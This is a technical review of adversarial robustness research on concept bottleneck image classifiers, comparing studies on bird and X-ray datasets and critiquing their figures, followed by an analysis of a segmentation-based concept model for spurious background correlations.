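*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a design that can learn from labels such as "hooked beak" and "white belly". Annotators can record these much faster than they can outline every wing and beak. Researchers disagree about whether the design makes a model harder to fool, partly because some attacks try to change the predicted class and others the predicted concepts.

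### From image to concepts to class

The model is a chain of two functions:

$$f(x) = h(g(x)).$$

The concept predictor $g$, usually a large image network, turns the image into $k$ concept scores, typically between 0 and 1. The class layer $h$ turns these into class scores. It is often a single layer of weights, so each class score is a weighted sum of the concept scores.

Most experiments use CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Annotators recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are grey. Researchers usually keep 112 of these and give every bird of a species the same values, so the 112 labels amount to a code for the species. A gull that faces away from the camera still has a label for its belly colour, which the predictor can only get right by recognising the species from other visible features.

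There are three ways to train the two stages. In independent training, $g$ learns from images and concept labels, and $h$ learns from the true concept labels without seeing any output of $g$. In sequential training, $g$ learns in the same way, but $h$ then learns from the scores that the finished $g$ produces. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(h(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

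where $L_Y$ is the loss for the class, $L_C$ is the loss for each concept, and $c_{ij}$ is the true value of concept $j$ in image $i$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the class.

Joint training tends to predict classes more accurately than sequential training but concepts less accurately. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) measured class errors on CUB of 19% with joint training and 24% with sequential training. The concept errors were 13% with joint training and 7% with sequential training.

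### Intervention and leakage

Since the class depends only on the concept scores, a person can correct the model while using it. Suppose a model grades arthritis from a knee X-ray and scores "bone spur on the femur" too high. A radiologist who sees no spur can lower the score, and $h$ recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues called this correction an intervention.

How well correcting a concept value works depends on how the model was trained. An independently trained class layer learns from true concept labels, so corrected values resemble its training inputs. A jointly trained class layer learns from the concept predictor's scores. If a plainly visible white belly never scored above 0.7 in training, entering 1 may shift the class prediction further than intended.

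Concept scores can also contain information other than the named property, which researchers call leakage. For example, a predictor might score "white belly" at about 0.7 for one gull species and 0.9 for another, though both have white bellies. A reader sees the same concept present in both, while the class layer can use the gap to tell the species apart. Joint training encourages leakage because any score that helps separate classes lowers the class loss. Sequential training doesn't rule it out, since $h$ still learns from graded scores.

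Sinha and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Mahinpei and colleagues as evidence of leakage. They also cite work from the same year by Margeloiu and colleagues, who computed saliency maps for single concepts and found that these did not show where the concept was in the image. Bottlenecks tied to image regions are designed to prevent this. Leakage is useful to an attacker because, if the class depends on small differences between concept scores, a small perturbation that alters them may be enough to change the class, even if every concept still looks right to a reader.

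### The case that a bottleneck helps

The argument for robustness is that a bottleneck throws away detail. An attacker can change thousands of pixel values in ways that have nothing to do with beaks or bellies, and a model that keeps only the concepts should ignore most of them. Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to put this on a mathematical footing. They measure a model's vulnerability by the length of the gradient of its output with respect to the image. By the chain rule, this gradient is a product for a bottleneck model:

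$$\nabla_x h(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_c h(c), \qquad c = g(x),$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of the concept scores. They argue that $g$ filters out irrelevant variation and $h$ works on a compressed input, so the product must be smaller than the gradient of an ordinary network.

The chain rule doesn't imply this. In their own experiments, the ordinary network has the same layers as the bottleneck models, including the narrow middle layer, and differs only in being trained without concept labels. Its gradient is therefore a product of the same form, and either product could be larger.

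Their argument from information theory has a similar gap. They measure the irrelevant information that the bottleneck removes as $H(Y|X,C) - H(Y|X)$, where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the class $Y$ given the image $X$, or given both the image and the concepts $C$. But the model computes the concepts from the image, so they add no information once the image is known, and the difference is always zero.

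In their experiments, Rasheed and colleagues attacked the class prediction using PGD. On CUB, the ordinary network was more accurate on clean images and at perturbation sizes of 0.0005 to 0.001, on a scale where colour values normally run from 0 to 1. At 0.005, the sequential model was 10.7 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network and 9.03 points more accurate than the joint model. This is an advantage under fairly weak attacks, since 0.005 is a little over 1/255, about a third of the usual ImageNet budget.

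They also used Concept MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with concept labels such as "contains a curved line". For perturbations larger than 0.1, the sequential model outperformed the joint one by 2.15 points and the ordinary network by 3.67. This dataset is a poor test of the idea because ten of the concept scores indicate which digit is shown, which leaves hardly any bottleneck.

Adversarial training reversed the result on CUB. After this training, the ordinary network was about nine points more accurate under attack than the bottleneck models, and it was more robust to perturbation sizes not used in training. It also stayed ahead under C&W, an attack that searches for the smallest Euclidean change that causes an error, and DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest class boundary. On the digits, the ordinary network was slightly more accurate under PGD, and the ranking under the other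 attacks depended on the perturbation size.

Rasheed and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network can adapt to the attacks it trains on, while a bottleneck model has to keep to its concepts. The result still weakens their conclusion that bottleneck models are inherently more robust, because anyone who needed a robust classifier would use adversarial training, and with it the bottleneck model did worse than the ordinary network on CUB. The part models of Sitawarin and colleagues, though, kept a small lead after PGD training.

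Even the lead without adversarial training may be partly an artefact of gradient masking. All three attacks in the study use gradients, and Rasheed and colleagues did not add a gradient-free attack to check for masking. They also varied the number of concepts for the digits to see whether more concepts made the model more robust. The joint model's accuracy under attack jumped once they had added four concepts, then rose and fell as they added more.

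### Changing the concepts while the class stays the same

An attacker may only want to change the concepts a model predicts. In the knee example, a falsely predicted bone spur could lead a doctor to prescribe drugs or recommend surgery even if the overall grade is correct. Sinha and colleagues therefore looked for perturbations that change the predicted concepts without changing the predicted class.

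The attack has three versions. Erasure removes a concept that the model detected, introduction adds concepts that it did not detect, and confounding does both. A concept counts as present if its score is at least 0.5. This rule has no useful gradient, so the attack works on the scores themselves. At each step it changes every pixel value slightly to lower the scores of the concepts to be erased or raise the scores of those to be introduced. Another term in the objective keeps the score of the original class high. The attack stops if the predicted class changes or the perturbation reaches its limit.

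Sinha and colleagues used 500 images from each of three datasets: Concept MNIST, CUB and a collection of knee X-rays with ten medical concepts on continuous scales. They left out images that the model had misclassified or whose concepts it had predicted badly. For the X-rays, they counted a concept as erased if its value changed by more than 2. The table shows how often erasure succeeded.

| Training | Digits (%) | CUB (%) | Knee X-rays (%) |
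|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Sequential | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| Hybrid | 51 | 59 | 54 |
| Joint, with defence | 22 | 32 | 5 |
| Hybrid, with defence | 18 | 23 | 1 |

Sinha and colleagues devised hybrid training, in which $g$ learns alone for the first half of training and both stages then learn together. An ordinary adversarial attack that did not target the concepts erased at most 4% of them.

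Introduction attacks were less effective on CUB. They added about 30 to 33 new concepts for every 100 that the model had originally found, and left at least 92 of those 100 in place. Confounding attacks did more damage to the concept list overall. In one set of results for the joint model, only 31% of a bird's original concepts remained.

Sequential training protected better than joint training against erasure, which agrees with what Rasheed and colleagues found for attacks on the class. Sinha and colleagues suspect that concepts learned jointly are more likely to depend on spurious correlations with the class. But when they confounded the X-ray concepts, the average value moved more in the sequential model (1.06) than in the joint one (0.57).

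The predicted class can stay the same even when most of the concepts behind it are erased. One reason is that, in a weighted sum, losses in some concepts can cancel out gains in others. Another is the cut-off at 0.5. A score that falls from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the displayed label from "present" to "absent", but $h$ uses the score itself, so its output barely changes. Some of the erasures may be of this kind, in which case the attack exploits how the explanation is displayed more than how the model classifies the image.

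The size of the perturbations is also unclear. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stated limit of 0.2 for CUB is 51/255, which is more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 and probably visible. But the erasure attack takes at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001, so it can change a value by at most 0.1, and raising the limit should have no effect. In the paper's results, raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the success rate against the joint model from 65% to 99%. One of the stated settings must be wrong or refer to a different scale. The success rates also don't show how well the attack would do at 8/255.

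### Training against concept attacks

The defence in the table is a form of adversarial training that Sinha and colleagues call robust concept learning. Its inner attack maximises the concept loss rather than the class loss:

$$\tilde{x} \leftarrow \tilde{x} + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_{\tilde{x}} \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(\tilde{x}),\,c_j\big).$$

Training then minimizes the sum of three losses: one for the class, one for the concepts on the clean image and one for the concepts on the attacked image.

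The defence lowered the success of erasure attacks by roughly half to two thirds on CUB and by more on the X-rays. After a confounding attack on CUB, a defended model kept 61% of a bird's original concepts, about twice as many as without the defence. The results for introduction attacks are harder to use because the main table gives 23% new concepts for the defended hybrid model on CUB, while a second table gives 7% for the same model and limit.

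This defense also increased errors on clean images. With joint training, the class error on CUB rose from 19% to 27% and the concept error from 13% to 19%. With hybrid training, the class error rose from 21% to 28% and the concept error from 11% to 18%. The eight-point rise in class error with joint training is about as much clean accuracy as ImageNet classifiers usually lose through adversarial training, though Sinha and colleagues describe the errors of defended and ordinary models as similar.

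Two results also suggest that the attack was too weak to test the defence properly. Doubling the perturbation limit on the X-rays left the success rate against the defended model at 1%, though a working attack should succeed more often with a larger limit. On CUB, the rate reached only 36% at a limit of 0.5, which is enough to turn any photograph uniform grey when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack's tiny steps or gradient masking could explain these results. The obvious next test would be an attack with larger steps and several random starts.

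### The smallest concept change that flips a class

In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (May 2026), Sridhar attacked the concept layer directly and asked how far an attacker would have to move the concept scores to change the class. If the class layer is a weighted sum, a formula gives this distance, so the attacker doesn't need to search.

Let $c$ be the list of concept scores, and let each class $k$ have a list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, so that its score is $w_k \cdot c + b_k$. The model predicts class $y$ and the attacker wants class $t$. The margin is the lead that $y$ has over $t$:

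$$m = (w_y \cdot c + b_y) - (w_t \cdot c + b_t).$$

The score of $t$ catches up fastest if the concept scores move in the direction $w_t - w_y$. The smallest change that closes the gap, and its length, are therefore

$$\delta = \frac{m}{\|w_t - w_y\|^2}\,(w_t - w_y), \qquad \|\delta\| = \frac{m}{\|w_t - w_y\|}.$$

As an invented example, take a model with three concepts and two classes, gull and tern, with both constants equal to zero.

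| Concept | Score | Weight for gull | Weight for tern | Difference (tern minus gull) | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked beak | 0.80 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.62 |
| Forked tail | 0.30 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Black cap | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |

The gull score is $2 \times 0.8 - 0.3 = 1.3$ and the tern score is $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$, so the margin is 0.8. The weight difference has length $\sqrt{4+4+1} = 3$. The smallest change that ties the two scores has length $0.8/3 \approx 0.27$ and brings both to about 0.77. Any further push in the same direction makes the model predict "tern".

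None of the three scores has crossed 0.5, so a reader would still see a bird with a hooked beak, no forked tail and no black cap, now labelled as a tern. The attacks by Sinha and colleagues do the opposite, as they change the listed concepts without changing the class.

With more than two classes, the attacker calculates the length of the change needed to reach each alternative class and picks the shortest. Sridhar tested this on 15 species from CUB, with 312 concepts, and found an average length of 0.46 for a standard model. If an attacker spread a change of that length evenly over all the concept scores, each would move by only 0.026.

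The severity of this threat depends on the attacker's access. The attacker needs the class layer's weights and the image's concept scores for the calculation, and must then be able to alter those scores. Someone who can write to a running model's memory could simply overwrite its answer instead. The interface for interventions is a more realistic route. A person or program with permission to correct concepts could use the formula to find the least conspicuous corrections that change a diagnosis.

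An attacker who can only change the image has a harder task, because the desired concept scores must be reachable by perturbing the pixels. The attacker also needs the weights of $g$, or a good substitute, and the attack is then an ordinary adversarial attack with the concept scores as an intermediate target. Sridhar connects the two settings by showing that if $g$ never magnifies a change by more than a factor $L$, a concept change $\delta_c$ needs an image change of length at least $\|\delta_c\|/L$. But $L$ can be enormous for a deep network, so this lower bound may be close to zero. Raising the required concept change raises the bound only if $L$ stays the same, and a higher bound does not prove Sridhar's further claim that image attacks become harder.

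Sridhar's proposed defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss that rewards a large $\|\delta\|$. The results depend heavily on the strength of this term.

| Strength of the term | Accuracy (%) | Average length of the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7 | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2 | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6 | 4,249.58 |

The abstract pairs the figure of over 4,200 with a 2.2% loss in accuracy, but accuracy fell by 10.6 points at the setting that produced that figure. At the recommended strength of 0.083, accuracy falls by 2 points.

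The lengths can't be right as measures of robustness. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 scores are never further apart than $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$. A model that recognises several species must predict a different species somewhere within that distance of every bird, so the smallest change that alters its prediction can't exceed 17.7 for any image, let alone average 4,250. Even 14.3 is hard to believe, since it corresponds to switching 204 of the 312 concepts from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

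One possible cause is a small constant that Sridhar's version of the formula adds to the margin so that the attack goes slightly beyond a tie. Training can shrink all the weights and biases of the class layer in proportion without changing any prediction. Dividing the added constant by a tiny weight difference then gives a huge length, although the model is no harder to fool. The paper reports only two examples of attacks on pixels, which are too few to show that SPECTRA works. In both, the standard model's prediction changed and the defended model's did not.

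### An image generator with editable concepts

In *Interpretable but Fragile?* (September 2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to explain why earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions. They suspected that the conclusion depends on the kind of change the model faces. To control that change, they used an image generator instead of attacking photographs. The generator is a network that turns a list of random numbers (the latent code) into a picture.

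A layer of editable concepts was inserted into the middle of the generator. Each concept has two numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and swapping them should add or remove the property in the finished picture. This allows two kinds of perturbation. A latent perturbation slightly changes the latent code, which alters the picture smoothly without targeting any particular property. A concept perturbation swaps the two numbers for each of a chosen number of concepts. In both cases, the classifiers receive only the resulting picture.

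The generator had 15 concepts for CUB. The other dataset was RIVAL-10, which has about 26,000 images in the ten categories of CIFAR-10, labelled with 18 visual attributes. The two classifiers were an ordinary ResNet-50 and a post-hoc bottleneck model, built on the same network after it was trained. To build the bottleneck model, the researchers projected the network's internal features onto directions that stand for concepts (concept activation vectors) and trained a new class layer on the result.

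A generated bird has no true species, so Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures on which the two classifiers agreed and treated the shared prediction as correct. They then measured the prediction flip rate, the share of pictures whose predicted class changes after a perturbation. The concept flip rate is the average number of generator concepts that change, and decision function sensitivity is how much the bottleneck model's own concept scores change.

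### Random perturbations and certificates

On CUB, random perturbations changed the bottleneck model's answers slightly more often than the ordinary model's. The smallest latent perturbation changed 31.4% of the bottleneck model's answers and 27.1% of the ordinary model's. Swapping one concept changed 45.0% and 42.7%, respectively, and swapping five changed 80.1% and 77.7%.

The bottleneck model did worse in all nine settings that Zhang and colleagues tried. After they corrected for the higher chance of a false positive across nine tests, only the difference for five swapped concepts remained significant. Even that result is a little shaky, because the test assumes five independent measurements, but they drew the five sets of 200 pictures from one pool and the sets could overlap. Still, the bottleneck may have a small disadvantage on CUB, since all nine differences went in the same direction.

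The two models barely differed on RIVAL-10. No latent perturbation changed more than 0.02% of either model's predictions, and swapping ten of the 18 concepts changed 6.22% of the ordinary model's predictions and 6.13% of the bottleneck model's. Classes such as truck and frog are easier to tell apart than 200 species of bird, so larger changes are possible without altering the prediction.

A flipped prediction can also be correct. Bird species differ in traits such as wing colour, so if the generator really changes the wing colour, a new species may be the right answer. The measure counts every change of class as a failure, so some of the high rates on CUB may come from the classifier responding correctly to the changed image.

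The number of altered concepts was a poor guide to whether the class would change. A latent perturbation that altered 3.15 concepts on average changed 86.3% of the ordinary model's answers, more than swapping five concepts outright did. The movement of the bottleneck model's own concept scores more closely matched how often the class changed, which makes sense because its class layer uses those scores.

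Zhang and colleagues also computed certificates by randomised smoothing, adding Gaussian noise to the latent code. On CUB, the ordinary model had the larger certified radius at every noise level, for example 0.103 against 0.092 at $\sigma = 0.1$. On RIVAL-10, the two models' radii were practically equal.

For the concepts, the noise randomly swaps each one with probability $\rho$. The certificate is the number of deliberate swaps that can't change the majority answer. For example, let $\rho = 0.1$, and suppose an attacker swaps one concept. Noisy copies in which that concept has the attacker's value make up 10% of the total before the attack and 90% after it. In the worst case, every copy with a wrong answer belongs to this group, so the attack multiplies the share of wrong answers by nine. To keep its majority, the right answer must start with more than $1 - 0.5/9 \approx 94.4\%$ of the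 copies.

On CUB, the average certified number of swaps was 0.002 for the ordinary model and 0.001 for the bottleneck model, so fewer than one bird picture in 200 had a guarantee against even a single swap. The averages were also close on RIVAL-10, at 1.83 for the ordinary model and 1.82 for the bottleneck model, so these certificates give no reason to prefer either model.

### Worst-case perturbations

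The difference was clearest when Zhang and colleagues searched for harmful perturbations instead of choosing them at random. They used one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, propagating gradients from the classifier back through the generator to the latent code or the concept values. The table gives accuracy on generated CUB pictures, with and without randomised smoothing.

| Attack | Size | Ordinary (%) | Bottleneck (%) | Ordinary, smoothed (%) | Bottleneck, smoothed (%) |
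|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5 | 37.5 | 33.5 | 47.0 |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0 | 23.5 | 16.5 | 33.5 |
| Concepts | 0.01 | 72.0 | 60.5 | 80.5 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 0.03 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 58.5 | 55.5 |

The bottleneck model was more robust to attacks on the latent code but less robust to attacks on the concepts. Zhang and colleagues interpret both results as effects of the bottleneck layer. Reducing the image to concepts filters out smooth changes that have no particular meaning, but relying on those concepts makes the model easier to attack by editing them.

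This reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers describe the attack as a stress test rather than a direct comparison of the models. They report a three-point gap under the stronger concept attack and give no margins of error.

The latent result also seems inconsistent with the earlier ones. Random latent noise changed the bottleneck model's answers slightly more often than the ordinary model's, and the bottleneck model had a smaller certified radius in latent space. Gradient masking could produce this pattern, and the study did not include a gradient-free attack to check for it.

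### How much depends on the task

Zhang and colleagues next made RIVAL-10 harder by adding classes. When they added ten that resembled the original ones, a moderate latent perturbation changed 8.01% of the ordinary ResNet-50's predictions and 6.10% of the bottleneck model's. They take such results as a sign that bottlenecks are most useful when classes are similar.

Their own experiments with another network, DenseNet-161, gave the opposite result. With the same added classes and the same perturbation, the ordinary DenseNet changed 6.68% of its answers and its bottleneck version changed 9.95%. When they swapped five concepts, the figures were 9.53% and 14.04%. The ordinary model had also been more robust on CUB, where many species look alike. The bottleneck model's advantage on similar classes therefore seems to be specific to one network on one dataset.

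The number of concepts mattered little. With 27 concepts instead of 18 and ten of them swapped, the flip rates were 9.42% for the ordinary model and 9.29% for the bottleneck model. With 36 concepts, the rates were 2.65% and 3.11%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some extra concepts are redundant and others unstable, but the first difference is far smaller than the variation between their samples, and the second is only about half a percentage point. They also ran the CUB tests on a prototype network, and its predictions flipped more often than the ordinary model's in all four reported settings.

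### Whether the findings conflict

Rasheed and colleagues found that bottlenecks help, while Sinha and colleagues found them fragile. Both studies perturbed pixels, but Rasheed and colleagues counted how often the class changed, and Sinha and colleagues counted how often the concepts changed while the class stayed the same. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the two studies conflict less than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they present their framework as a way to reconcile them. Both studies also compared training methods, and they mostly agree that sequential training is safer than joint training.

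The generator experiments can't settle the matter because their concept attack changes the picture by editing the generator's concepts, whereas Sinha and colleagues made the classifier misread a picture that hardly changed. The pictures are also synthetic, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ for real photographs that the generator would never produce. They also acknowledge that their post-hoc bottleneck on a frozen network may behave differently from one that learned its concepts from the start. They did not attack pixels, so their results have no bearing on robust accuracy at 4/255 or 8/255.

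A more direct test would give the same adversarial training to an ordinary network and to bottlenecks trained independently, sequentially and jointly, then run both AutoAttack and an attack on the concepts. None of the four studies did this. The closest was the CUB experiment by Rasheed and colleagues, in which the ordinary network scored about nine points higher.

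## Classifying from segmented regions and their concepts

A concept bottleneck usually gives each concept one score for the whole picture, so a high score for "webbed feet" doesn't show whether the evidence came from the bird's feet or from the lake behind them. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) present SEG-MIL-CBM, a model that cuts a picture into regions, scores the concepts in each region and adds up the regions' evidence to get the class score. Three large pretrained models supply the region outlines and concept labels, so neither has to be made by hand.

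The "MIL" in the name stands for multiple instance learning, a way to train on sets of items that are labeled only as a whole. Here, each set contains the regions of one image, and its label is the image's class.

### Cutting out the regions

The method starts from a list of candidate concepts, 369 of them for CUB. The list follows an earlier method, Label-Free CBM, which prompts the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) explain in *Show and Tell* that Label-Free CBM also prompts for the things most commonly seen around the class, so the list can include a bird's surroundings as well as its parts.

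CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, then picks the concepts that suit the picture. It turns pictures and phrases into vectors that point in similar directions when they match. If $v(u)$ is the vector of picture $u$ and $t_k$ that of concept $k$, the score of the concept is

$$q_k(u) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(v(u),\,t_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_r \exp\big(\cos(v(u),\,t_r)/\tau\big)},$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly the scores favour the best matches. The 32 concepts with the highest scores go on to the next step (64 for ImageNet and for Places365, a dataset of scenes).

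GroundingDINO, a detector that takes text as input, draws boxes around whatever matches each of these concepts. SAM, the Segment Anything Model, outlines the object in each box. CLIP then scores a cut-out of each outlined region against the full concept list. A filter discards regions that are tiny or cover more than half the picture, and merges regions that largely overlap. Up to 15 regions remain for a bird picture.

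The size limit may affect robustness. The filter discards regions that fill most of a photograph, such as a lake or forest, so it removes some misleading backgrounds before learning begins. None of the published ablations varies this limit.

### From regions to a class score

An image network turns cut-out $i$ into a list of features $h_i$, and a layer of weights turns these into concept scores $z_i = W_c h_i + b_c$. Each class $y$ has a weight for every concept, in the list $w_y$, and a constant $b_y$. The class score is

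$$\ell_y = \sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\,\big(w_y \cdot z_i + b_y\big), \qquad \alpha_{i,y} = \frac{\exp(u_{i,y})}{\sum_j \exp(u_{j,y})}.$$

The attention weight $\alpha_{i,y}$ sets how much region $i$ counts towards class $y$, and the weights for one class add up to 1. A small network computes $u_{i,y}$ from the features $h_i$. An optional factor boosts small regions. With the setting used on Waterbirds, a region one-sixteenth the size of another counts twice as much.

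Training minimises the usual classification loss plus 0.1 times a term that is smaller when the concept scores $z_i$ point in the same direction as CLIP's scores for the cut-out.

In an invented example, someone has pasted a sparrow onto a picture of a lake. The classes are "land bird" and "water bird", both constants are zero, and the size factor is switched off. The evidence in the table is $w_y \cdot z_i$, and the contribution is the evidence times the attention weight.

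| Region | Land bird: attention | Evidence | Contribution | Water bird: attention | Evidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.10 | 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.60 |
| Water | 0.2 | −2.0 | −0.40 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Class score | | | 1.75 | | | 0.35 |

The model predicts "land bird". With equal weights of one third, the scores would be 0.50 for "land bird" and 0.83 for "water bird", and the model would predict "water bird" because of the lake.

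The explanation uses the same numbers, keeping only the positive contributions to the predicted class. These are 2.10 for the bird and 0.05 for the sky, so the heatmap assigns 98% of the support to the bird and 2% to the sky. Each contribution can also be split by concept. Suppose the bird's evidence of 3.0 consists of 2.4 from "conical beak" (weight 1.5, score 1.6) and 0.6 from "brown back" (weight 1.0, score 0.6). Multiplying these by the attention weight of 0.7 shows that the beak contributes 1.68 to the class score and the back contributes 0.42.

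This is an advantage over a heatmap from a separate method, because the displayed numbers are terms of the sum that produced the answer. But the displayed heatmap leaves out the negative terms, so a reader wouldn't learn that the water counted against "land bird" or that it was the main support for the other class.

### Waterbirds and Pawrious

Waterbirds places birds from CUB on backgrounds from Places365. Its two bird types and two background types make four groups. Few birds in the training set are on the wrong background, but half of those in the test set are. Eisenberg and colleagues made the Pawrious dataset with an image generator. It shows companion dogs and working dogs in snow or jungle. In the training set, 90% of the companion dogs are in snow and 90% of the working dogs are in jungle.

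The table gives worst-group accuracy. Post-hoc CBM and Label-Free CBM score concepts for the whole image, while SALF-CBM, the model from *Show and Tell*, makes a map for each concept.

| Method | Waterbirds (%) | Pawrious (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.0 | 75.6 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 57.9 | 19.3 |
| Label-Free CBM | 54.6 | 46.7 |
| SALF-CBM | 65.1 | not tested |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 72.0 | 87.4 |
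| GroupDRO | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| DFR | 92.9 | not tested |

The older concept models do worse than models trained the ordinary way on both datasets. On Pawrious they score below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that they rely largely on the snow or jungle. Naming concepts therefore doesn't by itself protect a model against a spurious correlation.

SEG-MIL-CBM's 6.9-point lead on Waterbirds is measured against a single run of SALF-CBM, which Eisenberg and colleagues programmed themselves because its full training code was not public. The lead was larger in the first version of their paper, *From Segments to Concepts* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025), which reported 85.5% for SEG-MIL-CBM on Waterbirds, about level with GroupDRO. That version used one attention weight per region for all classes, but it's unclear whether this explains the drop to 72.0% in the later version.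 The Pawrious figures are the same in both versions to the second decimal, so they probably come from the older model.

SEG-MIL-CBM probably gives up little average accuracy for its gain, even though its average on Waterbirds is 85.7% and that of ordinary training is 97.3%. The two averages can't have been calculated the same way. Ordinary training gets only 60.0% of one group right, and even the smallest group makes up about 11% of the test images, so its average over the test set can't exceed about 95.6%. The 97.3% is presumably weighted by each group's share of the training set, where birds on mismatched backgrounds are rare. With the same weighting, the published group accuracies for one variant of SEG-MIL-CBM give an average of roughly 95% to 97%.

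GroupDRO and DFR address the problem directly. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues published with Waterbirds in 2020, trains the network to minimise its loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. This is the min-max problem of adversarial training, with the worst group in place of the worst perturbation. DFR retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using group-balanced data. Both methods require group labels for the images they train on, and neither explains its predictions.

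The need for group labels doesn't explain the gap on Waterbirds, since four other methods in the comparison train without them and reach between 78.7% and 90.4%. Eisenberg and colleagues also used group labels on the validation set to choose SEG-MIL-CBM's settings. On Pawrious, SEG-MIL-CBM is level with GroupDRO in worst-group accuracy and has much higher average accuracy, 97.7% against 90.8%. Someone who only wants a model that ignores the background has better options on Waterbirds, so SEG-MIL-CBM makes sense mainly for someone who also wants to see the evidence for its predictions.

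### Where the gain comes from

Eisenberg and colleagues removed parts of the model one at a time and trained each version three times. These runs used a transformer as the image network, while the 72.0% comes from a ResNet-50.

| Variant | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 71.3 ± 1.3 |
| Attention computed from concept scores | 72.2 ± 0.9 |
| No training towards CLIP's concept scores | 72.0 ± 0.6 |
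| Equal weights for all regions | 66.5 ± 0.4 |
| Whole picture as a single region | 68.7 ± 1.1 |

Segmentation with attention adds 2.6 points to the whole-picture model. That is less than half of the lead over SALF-CBM, because the whole-picture model already beats SALF-CBM by 3.6 points. Segmentation with equal weights makes the model worse than no segmentation, as in the example of the sparrow on the lake.

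The concepts seem to contribute nothing to robustness. Worst-group accuracy stays the same without the term that ties the 369 scores to CLIP, even though the scores then no longer have to correspond to their names. Eisenberg and colleagues accept this and regard the term as a way to keep the explanation readable.

They also used 1,000 test pictures to check how far the trained model still depends on the background. When they merged all the retained regions of a picture into one cut-out, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%. When they gave the model only the pixels outside those regions, worst-group accuracy fell to 30.3%, but the model still correctly classified more than 90% of the birds with matching backgrounds. So the model has learned the shortcut and relies on it when it is given little else. The first result suggests that a simple cut-out of the foreground works better than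 learned attention over separate regions.

### Whether the explanation matches the decision

Eisenberg and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests of the explanations on 3,000 CUB pictures, removing or restoring whole regions instead of pixels. They removed a region by setting its features $h_i$ to zero and then recomputed everything, including the attention weights. This avoids the grey holes that make pixel tests hard to interpret, although a zeroed region still receives some attention.

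| Order of regions | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Same prediction from top region alone (%) | Prediction changed without top five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full contribution | 0.444 | 0.670 | 90.5 | 22.2 |
| Attention weight only | 0.445 | 0.670 | 90.5 | 22.2 |
| Size of region | 0.475 | 0.657 | 84.8 | 18.3 |
| Concept evidence only | 0.474 | 0.650 | 83.5 | 19.8 |
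| Random | 0.555 | 0.620 | 68.2 | 6.9 |

The model's own ranking of the regions is the best, so the heatmap points to regions that matter. But attention alone ranks them just as well, and concept evidence alone does about as well as sorting them by size. The test therefore supports the explanation's account of which regions matter, but provides very little evidence that it identifies the right concepts in them.

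To test the concept names, the team matched 279 of the 369 concepts to CUB's annotated attributes. Of the five attributes the explanation ranked highest for a picture, 26.3% were correct on average, compared with 9.7% for a random choice. A simpler method that names regions by attention got 29.9% right, but the full explanation did slightly better when the measure covered the whole ranking (18.4% against 17.1%). Rough phrase matching may account for some of the errors, but the highlighted region is still more reliable than the concept attached to it.

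The attention network computes its weights directly from the features $h_i$, bypassing the concept bottleneck, and these features can encode anything. In the example, suppose the attention weights for "land bird" shift from 0.7 on the bird and 0.2 on the water to 0.2 on the bird and 0.7 on the water. The score for "land bird" drops from 1.75 to −0.75 and the model predicts "water bird", although no concept score has changed. The explanation would show the new weights but could not account for them in terms of concepts.

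Computing attention from the concept scores closes this path and did not reduce accuracy in the ablation, so there is little reason to keep the original design. Leakage is still possible because the 369 concept scores are graded.

### SALF-CBM and DCBM

SALF-CBM also locates its concepts, but it has no segmentation step. To make CLIP focus on one spot at a time, Benou and Riklin Raviv drew a red circle at each of 49 grid positions on every training picture. They recorded how well each concept matched at each position, which gave a map for each concept. They trained one layer to predict these maps from an ordinary network's features. The model pools each map into a single score and computes the class from the scores. On ImageNet it reached 76.3% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network.

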